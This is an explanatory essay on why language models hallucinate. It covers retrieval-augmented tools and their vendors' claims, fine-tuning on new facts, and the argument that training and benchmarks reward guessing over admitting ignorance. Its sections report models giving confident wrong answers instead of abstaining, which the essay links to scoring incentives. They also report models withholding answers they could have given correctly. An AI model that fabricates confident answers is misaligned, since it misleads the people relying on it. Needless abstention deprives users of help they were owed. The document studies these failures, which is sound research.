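The best-documented case of the missing-knowledge explanation influencing an investment involves Pinecone, which sells a vector database, a system that stores and searches vectors like those above. In April 2023 it raised $100 million at a $750 million valuation in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *A.I. startup that gets us ‘closer to general intelligence’* (Gyasi, 2023) reports that investors had valued it at $168 million in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out.

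Three members of the firm published their reasons on the day of the announcement, in *Investing in Pinecone* (Levine, Talluri and Bornstein, 2023). They begin with the new kinds of software that language models make possible, then turn to the problem that "LLMs hallucinate and are stateless", where "stateless" means that a model keeps nothing from one request to the next. They explain hallucination mainly by missing knowledge: "Often, the information the user needs is simply not in the training set." Two sentences later they propose feeding the model a company's own data, and the next part of the memo presents Pinecone as the way to do it.

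Levine and colleagues give the example of a model that subtracts $25 billion in costs from $95 billion in revenue and gives Apple's gross margin for the last quarter as $63 billion. They identify three faults in this answer, and retrieval would help with some more than others.

- The revenue figure is out of date. Retrieval can correct this if the archive contains the latest report.
- The figures come from "another fruit company's financial statements", as the memo jokes. The right document would correct this too, but a search by similarity can also cause such a mix-up.
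- The subtraction is wrong, because 95 minus 25 is 70. Supplying the right figures does not teach a model to subtract, and a calculator would be a better remedy.

Retrieval could have hidden the third fault, since Apple's reports state the gross margin and the model could have copied it. Retrieval would not help with a sum that no document contains. The memo still attributes all three faults to prediction from internet data that often lacks the needed information.

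The investment does well on the first test of steering, because the investors stated their explanation at the time. However, they stated it in a public memo, and venture capital firms use such memos to promote the companies they invest in. On the second test, the remedy came before the boom. Lewis and colleagues described retrieval in 2020, and Pinecone introduced its database in 2021. The explanation therefore cannot have created the product, though it may have attracted money to it.

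The investors also had other reasons. Pinecone's number of paying customers had grown eightfold in three months, to about 1,600, and companies could use its database for product recommendations without any language model. When it announced the funding, Pinecone advertised "long-term memory for AI" and did not mention hallucination. Its valuation rose more than fourfold in 14 months, but the large new market that ChatGPT created in that time could account for the rise by itself. The memo shows that the missing-knowledge explanation was part of the case for investing, but not that Andreessen Horowitz would have refused without it.

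### The vector database after the boom

Levine and colleagues argued that existing databases were designed for other kinds of work, but their makers soon added vector search. In December 2024 Willison quoted the search engineer Jo Kristian Bergum, who thought embeddings had never needed "an entirely new infrastructure category". By late 2025 Verma, who had doubted Pinecone's prospects since 2024, was calling vector search a "checkbox feature" of cloud platforms. Amazon added it to its DynamoDB database in August 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Amazon brings native real-time vector search to DynamoDB* (2026) reports.

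Pinecone struggled with this competition. According to CTech's *AI database startup Pinecone weighs sale amid rising competition*, which cites The Information, Pinecone lost Notion, a prominent customer, and talked to bankers about a possible sale. In September 2025 it moved its founder, Edo Liberty, from chief executive to chief scientist (Pinecone, 2025). It was still publishing under its own name on 30 November 2026, when Nazimov (2026) described changes to its systems in *Our data plane doesn't run on Postgres anymore*.

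Pinecone has also changed what it offers. In 2023 investors backed it as a separate storage layer for AI. *Pinecone releases Nexus into public preview* (Dotson, 2026) describes a product that organises a company's documents in advance, so that AI agents can work across dozens of files instead of collecting small passages. In October 2026 Pinecone released pg_pinecone, free software that searches inside Postgres, a much older database, and does not require a Pinecone account.

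Investors are still funding vector database firms, though. Actian, itself a database company, reports that Qdrant raised $50 million in March 2026. Customers evidently still want retrieval but have less reason to buy a special database for it. Pinecone's difficulties are therefore weak evidence against the missing-knowledge explanation, and its funding was weak evidence for it.

### Legal research tools

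Legal publishers made some of the boldest claims for retrieval. They already owned large collections of cases and statutes, and lawyers had become wary of chatbots after a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases ChatGPT had invented. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, said its assistant "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

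In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims with 202 legal questions, which they registered before the study so that they couldn't choose questions to suit the results. They gave the questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4 without documents, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support it, and as "incomplete" if it was a refusal or was correct but lacked the necessary citations.

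| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated ÷ (accurate + hallucinated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI responded, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Much of their advantage therefore came from answering fewer questions, which a developer can achieve without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, so it often had no relevant source.

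Some errors began in the search. When Magesh and colleagues asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*. The case is real, but Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion. The software had probably matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name, William Luther. LexisNexis could still call the citation hallucination-free in the narrow sense that its link led to a real document.

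Other errors came from misreading. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. It also credited a court with recognising players' rights over what they made in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the game's operator. A larger archive would not have prevented either mistake. These errors can also be harder to catch than an invented case, because the link leads to a real document that the reader has to study to find the problem.

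The questions were deliberately difficult. About a third concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts, and a tenth contained a false assumption. However, the tools also made many errors on general research questions, including some from exam preparation courses. Magesh and colleagues ran their tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards. The percentages therefore no longer describe current products, but they do show that the vendors' claims were wrong at the time.

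### When the documents do not contain the answer

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a commercial tool failed because of its search or its model. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Google researchers, separated the two by checking whether the supplied documents contained enough information for a definite answer. If someone asks which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the document adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille last weekend. The test doesn't check whether the documents are true, so false documents can count as sufficient.

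The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the documents. It was right on 93 per cent of the 115 examples that people had also labelled. They then compared models on about 1,450 questions from three existing tests, some about recent events and others requiring several facts. In one test, 55 per cent of the questions came with insufficient documents.

Documents improved the models' overall performance but made them abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84 per cent of questions without documents and on 52 per cent with them. GPT-4o's share fell only from 34 to 31 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100 to 19 per cent, though its refusal to answer anything without documents was probably due partly to the instructions it received. Fewer abstentions are welcome when correct answers replace them, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient.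 Joren and colleagues suggest that having any document may make a model more confident. Tests that give no credit for abstention could also encourage models to answer rather than abstain when a search fails.

Search was one weakness, but the models also made mistakes when the documents were sufficient. Larger models did well on these questions, while smaller ones often failed even though the documents contained the answer. In these cases, the models usually gave a wrong answer more often than they abstained.

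Models answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly even when the documents were insufficient, because they already knew the answer, could work it out from partial information or guessed well. A system that abstained on all such questions would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence and made the system abstain when the combined score was low. Among the answers the system gave, the share that were correct rose by 2 to 10 per cent. Models trained on examples with "I don't know" as the answer did less well and still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* recommends checking whether the documents are sufficient before the model writes an answer, which treats fabrication partly as a failure to recognise that knowledge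 is missing.

### Searching the news

News should suit retrieval, because it is newer than the training data and often easy to find online. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of eight AI search tools. Its researchers gave each tool 200 excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3.

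ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its responses, and it never declined to answer. Missing knowledge doesn't explain this well, because the articles were easy to find. The tools may have searched badly or lacked permission to read some sites, but they didn't have to invent an answer in either case. Identifying an article from an excerpt is an unusual request, so the figures probably overstate how often people ran into such errors in everyday use.

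The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested AI assistants on more ordinary questions about the news in an October 2025 study. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common problem was poor sourcing, such as missing or misleading references, which affected 31 per cent. Major inaccuracies affected 20 per cent. This figure is closer to a fabrication rate, though it also includes outdated information. Some assistants still named Francis as the pope after his death in April 2025, although a search would have found his successor. Companies have since replaced the models behind these products, so newer versions may do better.

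### Training a model on new facts

Retrieval leaves the model's parameters as they are. Developers can also try to put missing facts into the parameters through fine-tuning, which Levine and colleagues dismissed as expensive and too inflexible for information that keeps changing. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found another objection, in a study titled *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

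In "Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?", researchers first asked one of Google's PaLM 2 models a large number of factual questions, several times each, to learn which answers it already knew. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts. The copies learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones. As they learned the unknown facts, they made more mistakes on other questions, including questions about facts that the original model had known. The number of mistakes rose roughly in line with the number of unknown facts learned.

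The likely reason is that training a model to state facts it doesn't have also teaches it to answer even when it lacks the relevant fact. Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping the training early avoided most of the damage, because the model had not yet learned many of the unknown examples. Their study covered short factual questions and one family of models, so it doesn't rule out adding knowledge by other means, such as further pretraining on a lot of text. But it shows that some ways of supplying missing facts can increase fabrication.

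### Facts that the model already has

When retrieval corrects an error, the model did not necessarily lack the fact. An experiment in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows why. The researchers wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, except for one detail that ruled one of them out. In a simplified example, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the description is of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. A model may still choose Einstein because he is strongly associated with the theory. The researchers also asked about the decisive detail separately for each candidate, to check whether the model knew it.

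They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 without web search, each at two levels of reasoning. The models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5 to 37 per cent of cases. In 36 to 80 per cent of these errors, the model had answered both separate questions correctly, and in at most 5.5 per cent it had got both wrong. More reasoning reduced Claude's error rate from 24 to 6 per cent but slightly increased Gemini's.

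When the researchers put profiles of both scientists in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4 per cent. The profiles corrected many errors about facts the models knew, probably by making the decisive detail harder to overlook. This supports retrieval as a remedy, but it also makes retrieval's success weak evidence that knowledge was missing. Kim and colleagues' finding that different wording can bring out a correct answer also suggests that models can make errors about facts they know. The scientist descriptions were deliberately confusing, so the experiment does not show how often failures of recall cause fabrication in ordinary use.

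Having the information in the prompt does not always help either. The same researchers wrote 500 everyday problems in which an obvious answer conflicted with a stated condition. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, for example, many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there. Error rates on the 500 problems ranged from 3.6 per cent for Gemini to 36 per cent for DeepSeek.

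Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, studied how this tendency might develop by training small models on an artificial map of ten points joined by one-way connections. Each prompt listed some of the connections and asked for a route that used only those. Early in training, the models often used connections that were on the full map but not in the prompt. They had learned the map before they learned to follow the list. Models trained on a fifth of the available examples eventually learned to do both, but those trained on a thousandth kept using unlisted connections however long the training lasted.

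A ten-point map is very different from a commercial assistant, and Dai and colleagues cannot show that large models ignore documents for the same reason. If large models do, the risk should be greatest when a new document contradicts something repeated many times in the training text, such as a well-known company policy that has since changed. An assistant could then find the new policy, put it in the prompt and still give the customer the old one.

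## Do training and tests reward guessing?

A model that lacks a fact could still say so. The incentive explanation is that models guess because developers reward guesses more than admissions of ignorance. An early version attributes the guessing to the example answers developers use in post-training, and a later, better-known version attributes it to the tests they use to compare models.

### Learning to answer without knowing

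John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the early argument in a lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023. Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* calls him the lead developer of ChatGPT. According to the news site The Decoder, he said that a pretrained model contains something like a graph of facts, and that fine-tuning teaches it how to use the graph.

Suppose the training examples include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model already has this fact, the example trains it to report facts it has. Another example asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". If the model's earlier training didn't cover the film, this example teaches it to make things up, even though the answer is correct. The people who write such examples can't easily avoid this because they don't know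 which facts the model has.

Leo Gao had described much the same problem in 2021, in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Someone who has looked up a fact states it confidently, and a model that copies the person will sound equally confident without having looked anything up. Goldberg (2023) restated Schulman's argument at greater length and limited it to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. When a training example contains a fact the model lacks, the model may memorise that one answer, which does little harm. But developers want the model to generalise from its examples, and the general lesson of this one is to answer whether or not it knows.

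Schulman's main remedy was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from the scores they receive. Invented answers are usually wrong, so they should score badly. Goldberg suggested high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for declining to answer and strongly negative scores for errors, but warned that this is hard to get right. A model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it, so developers may first have to teach the phrase with examples.

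Schulman also saw a weakness in how OpenAI scored answers at the time. Human raters picked which of two answers they preferred, but their choices did not show how much worse a false answer was. The raters often lacked the information to check a claim, so they rewarded "what's convincing, what sounds right".

The fine-tuning experiment by Gekhman and colleagues tested Schulman's conjecture and largely supported it. The damage from training on unknown facts spread to unrelated subjects, as we'd expect if the model had learned a general habit of guessing. For example, learning unfamiliar answers about where places are could make a model worse at naming company founders.

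Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Half the questions in this training set were unknown to the model. After full training on the original answers, the model got 39 per cent of the test questions right and 61 per cent wrong. With the replacements, it answered 56 per cent of the questions and got 62 per cent of those right, or 34 per cent right and 21 per cent wrong overall. Wrong answers fell by about two-thirds, but correct answers fell too, so the more reliable model would score lower on a test that counts only correct answers.

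A general habit of guessing may not be the whole explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work in which newly taught answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. In that case, the model would be repeating a recently learned answer where it doesn't belong. Under either explanation, teaching a model new facts in post-training carries a risk of fabrication.

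Meta acted on this idea. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical report, states the principle that post-training should make a model "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge, and cites Gekhman and colleagues. Meta's engineers generated questions from the pretraining text, sampled the model's answers, and wrote refusals for questions it consistently got wrong. This is one of the clearer cases of an explanation steering a fix, because the developers named the explanation and the procedure would have made little sense without it. We can't tell from the citation alone whether the explanation or the procedure came first, since the report appeared only two months after Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, but Schulman's argument was by then more than a year old.

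### How error-free text produces errors

The later argument comes from Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, then all at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They released it as a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. The first part shows that a model pretrained on text containing no false statements can still produce false statements.

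This needs a proof because some models never make errors, such as one that always answers "I don't know" or one that only recites true sentences from its training text. But such models are bad at predicting new text, which is the aim of pretraining.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid text with the task of judging whether a given text is valid. They imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in real writing, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take the quiz. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise rejects it. They prove that

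error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes an error, the misclassification rate is the share of the quiz it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces texts it would classify as valid and how often such texts occur in real writing.

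For a person whose birthday the model has never seen, one date is valid and 364 are errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It is right about the 364 errors but wrong about the true date, which makes up half the quiz, so the misclassification rate is 50 per cent. Because the model accepts nothing, δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, almost exactly the 364 in 365 found by counting.

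The proof deals separately with texts that the model accepts and texts that it rejects. Each error the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

Calibration matters when the model rejects valid texts. Suppose the valid texts it rejects make up 30 per cent of real writing, and so 15 per cent of the quiz. If δ is zero, the model must also produce rejected texts 30 per cent of the time. Because it gives each rejected text a low probability, and few of them are valid compared with the number of possible errors, nearly all of that 30 per cent must be errors.

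Pretraining should keep δ small. If the model gave accepted texts too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by one factor and rescaling would improve its predictions, and training would normally have made that improvement already. Post-training can make δ larger. A model trained to answer "I don't know" much more often than its training text does is miscalibrated in this sense, and the theorem then allows a low error rate. The model's confidence estimates for its answers can still be accurate, because δ measures how often it produces certain texts, not how likely it rates an answer to be right. The theorem therefore does not show that fabrication is inevitable in a finished assistant.

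The theorem also helps to predict which errors survive. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the preprint, uses pet photographs as an example. From enough labelled photographs, software can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to tell a pet's birthday from its picture, because birthdays don't follow patterns. Spelling does follow patterns, so large pretrained models rarely misspell words.

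Some models also fail on things that do follow a pattern. Older language models predicted each word from only the previous two, so after "She lost it and was completely out of", they could not determine whether the next words should be "her mind" or "his mind". If the "She" and "He" versions of the sentence were equally common, such a model would choose wrongly at least half the time. Current models have similar difficulty counting letters. The remedy here is a better model. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled out "DEEPSEEK" and correctly counted one D, while the company's V3 model answered two or three.

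### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues replace the quiz with a simpler measure, the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should give a false date for at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions.

Although a model could memorise the facts it sees only once, their number indicates how many facts the training text leaves out. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method behind this estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of a naturalist's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of species not yet on the list. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many questions will probably be about birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated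 pretrained model gives arbitrary dates for those.

The full result has several corrections. With a singleton rate s and N training examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent that

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. The next correction depends heavily on the amount of data. With a billion examples, a singleton rate of 20 per cent and no miscalibration, the guaranteed error rate is about 19 per cent. With a million examples it is about 8 per cent, and with 10,000 there is no guarantee. Saying that a 20 per cent singleton rate gives a 20 per cent error rate is therefore a good approximation only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, some calibrated model can keep its error rate close to s, so the bound could not be much stronger.

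The result assumes that people ask about facts as often as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues call a version of this assumption unrealistic, though they expect more errors when it does not hold. They also concede that the singleton rate does not account for invented books and articles. Authors and publishers mention their work in many places, so few references should appear only once, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models represent this information badly, an explanation closer to compression than to incentives.

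Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the singleton result by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained simple models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The error rate could stay below the singleton rate because the models also became less well calibrated, as the theorem allows.

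They then fine-tuned four small transformer models, the type of network behind current assistants, on invented biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer errors. In the smallest model, repeating 5 per cent of the biographies ten times late in training cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40 per cent without worsening prompted recall. The repetition made the model overconfident about some facts, so it produced ones it was unsure of less often. But in the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current assistants, late repetition increased errors and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10 per cent.

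These experiments support the general relationship, but they are not a fully independent check. The journal that published them in February 2026 lists the reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala.

### Why a guess beats an abstention

Pretraining can explain where a model's guesses come from, but post-training should teach the model to withhold them. Kalai and colleagues use the second part of their argument to explain why post-training often fails to do this.

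Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. Under binary grading, giving the answer earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. On 10,000 questions about birthdays the models don't know, a model that guesses will get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, and will still rank above a model that abstains on all of them and scores zero.

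For the preprint, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that appeared in popular model rankings in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The exception, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations, so an invented answer could score higher than "I don't know".

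The survey is good evidence about how developers rank models, but weaker evidence about what causes fabrication, because most of the ten tests measure mathematics, programming, reasoning or instruction-following. SWE-bench, for example, has a model repair software and then runs the software to check the repair. A model could learn to attempt every repair without learning to invent facts such as people's birthdays, and nobody has shown how much the first habit leads to the second.

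A test also can't change a model by itself. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use the scores to choose among data, designs and training methods, so a method that reduces both false answers and accuracy will look like a failure. This is plausible, and Gekhman and colleagues' "I don't know" experiment did reduce both. But Kalai and colleagues' preprint does not document a laboratory rejecting such a method because of its score.

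OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its models' results on SimpleQA. The lower rows of the table show what each model would score per 100 questions if points were deducted for errors.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Abstained | 1 | 52 |
| Score if an error costs nothing | 24 | 22 |
| Score if an error costs 0.04 points | 21 | 21 |
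| Score if an error costs 1 point | −51 | −4 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −201 | −56 |

The older model, o4-mini, has two more correct answers and 49 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty for an error is less than 2/49, or about 0.04 points. Errors matter so little in very few uses of an assistant. With a penalty of one point, though, both models score below zero, so the test would favour a useless program that answered nothing over either of them.

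When Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison for the *Nature* paper with GPT-5-mini, the accuracy gap was wider, and the break-even penalty for a wrong answer rose to about 0.08 points. They also told both models to make their best guess every time. GPT-5-mini's accuracy then rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 per cent, while its wrong answers rose from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent. About nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini had ranked lower on accuracy because it guessed less, even though it could answer at least as many questions correctly.

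The comparison also counts against a strong version of the explanation. OpenAI released the model that abstained more even though it scored lower on accuracy, so binary grading may discourage such a decision but evidently doesn't prevent it.

### Telling the model how it will be scored

Examiners have long deducted points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and students adjust their guessing accordingly. Kalai and colleagues want the tests that dominate rankings to deduct points too, and to state the rule in the question, which they call using an open rubric.

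The rule can offer partial credit, t, for abstaining, 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering then earns p on average, so it pays only if p is greater than t. Equivalently, abstaining can earn nothing while an error costs L points. An answer is then worth p − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

p > L/(1 + L)

If a model loses 1 point for an error, it should answer when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. The threshold is 75 per cent for a 3-point penalty and 90 per cent for a 9-point penalty.

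When a test states its penalty for wrong answers, one model can do well under several scoring rules. The size of the penalty also matters less, because the test measures whether the model can adjust to it. If the penalty is hidden, the model has to guess how cautious the examiner wants it to be, and developers could argue endlessly about how large the penalty should be.

For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring rule would affect a developer's decision to adopt a fix. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The fix was a simple consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, then judged whether the answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. Each cell in the table shows the average score per question without the check, followed by the score with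 it.

| | No rule stated, errors cost 0 | No rule stated, errors cost 1 | Rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

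The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column. But it also cut Gemini's wrong answers from 28 to 9 per cent of questions and GPT-5's from 44 to 14 per cent, as the difference between the first two columns shows. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check despite this large reduction in fabrication.

The check also improved every score in the second column, where errors were penalised one point but the model was not told. Penalising errors was therefore enough to make the fix score better. Telling the models about the one-point penalty also raised all four scores, even without the check, with Grok 4 going from 0.02 to 0.22.

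The small gains in the third column are less impressive than they look because they come from a second attempt rather than from abstaining when the answers disagree. With no penalty for errors, the instructions were never to abstain, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

The experiment shows that different scoring would make one fix look better, but not that it would produce models that fabricate less, because the researchers did not train any model on the new scoring or follow what a laboratory did with the results. In a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala had called the preprint's work "entirely theoretical", and the link between scoring and better models is still theoretical in the later paper.

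### Do models follow the stated rule?

Open rubrics can work well only if models adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt. The four leading models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all of them scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

Smaller models seem to respond more to a prompt's wording than to the threshold it sets. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave 12 versions of open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a threshold of 75 per cent. They abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average, and on 91 per cent when Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". With that line included, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent reduced abstention by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should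 increase it.

Without the line, some decisions were inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. A model might abstain at a threshold of 50 per cent and then answer the same question at 90 per cent. In the worst case, such inconsistency affected 40 per cent of a model's questions.

The models might have ignored the threshold because they could not estimate how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this by showing them one of their own answers, stating its probability of being correct, and asking whether to give it or abstain. They still barely responded to the threshold, averaging 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Larger models probably do better, but a model that abstains more often hasn't necessarily understood the rule.

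Training with the rule in the prompt has also had mixed results. Moon cites one study in which a model trained with reinforcement learning did not adjust its decisions to the stated threshold, and another in which a single model trained on many penalties responded only weakly to them. These experiments suggest that rewriting the tests would be only the first step, but they were small and don't show what a large laboratory could achieve.

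### Would users accept more abstentions?

An assistant that often declines to answer may be more reliable but less useful. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *I-CALM* using PopQA, a test with many questions about obscure subjects. With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97 per cent of the questions, and 53 per cent of its answers were wrong. When the researchers told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29 per cent, and 22 per cent of those answers were wrong.

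When Zong and colleagues then made the model guess at the questions it had declined, they found that it had withheld more than half of the correct answers it could have given. The effect was extreme in Meta's small Llama 3 8B, which answered only 0.2 per cent of the questions.

Their own method did better. It asks the model for its confidence, gives it some principles about honesty, and tells it that a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.4. GPT-5 mini then answered 56 per cent of the questions and kept 81 per cent of its correct answers. Under that scoring, answering beats abstaining on average only if the answer is more than 70 per cent likely to be right, but only 64 per cent of the model's answers were right. Announcing the scoring improved the model's choices, but it still answered too readily.

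These figures don't measure what people want. Some may prefer a confident guess, and Schulman's remark about raters suggests that developers who train on human approval will reward one. The right balance also depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a wrong acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for how much weight a lift can carry. In an example from Zong and colleagues, someone who has had an accident asks how long they have to file a claim. A friend who has only watched television dramas about lawyers should say "I don't know", while someone who recently filed a similar claim might reasonably answer.

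People rarely attach a confidence threshold to their questions, as Kalai and colleagues admit, so an assistant has to judge from context how serious an error would be. An open rubric removes that task by stating the penalty for errors. A model could therefore do well on the new tests and still misjudge when an ordinary user needs caution. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, and suggest that such tests could measure how well a model makes this judgement. Examiners would then have to agree on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which open rubrics let them avoid.

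### Who is responsible for the scoring?

The incentive explanation moves some responsibility from the companies that sell assistants to the people who write tests, many of whom work at universities. This suits OpenAI, but there is a fair argument for sharing the blame. If customers and investors compare models by accuracy, a company that makes its model more cautious will fall in the rankings while its competitors keep guessing. No single company can easily change that, so OpenAI wants the main tests to change and expects little from a few extra tests of hallucination.

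But developers also choose which figures to publish. SimpleQA already separates wrong answers from abstentions, and Kalai and colleagues note that people often use its accuracy as the headline result although its creators did not intend that, which is the fault of whoever chose that figure. Developers also set the rewards in their own training, and they don't need a public test to penalise false answers. Goldberg suggested doing so in 2023, more than two years before the preprint, so the remedy did not come from the incentive explanation, which added a reason to change the public tests as well. The best evidence that those tests hold laboratories back would be an internal record of a team dropping a fix that reduced false answers because the fix also lowered a benchmark score.

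## Can models recognise and admit what they do not know?

A penalty for wrong answers can reduce fabrication only if the model has some internal signal that distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't. Without one, a penalised model could only abstain at random or on everything. Researchers have found several such signals, though none is fully dependable.

### Asking a model how sure it is

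*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the best-known early tests, on models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, the researchers had a model answer a question, then asked it whether its answer was true or false. They took the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. The method worked better in larger models, and better still when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the same question.

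They also trained models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to get a question right. The predicted probability rose appropriately when the prompt contained a relevant document, which makes a correct answer more likely. The predictions were less well calibrated on kinds of questions that the training had not covered.

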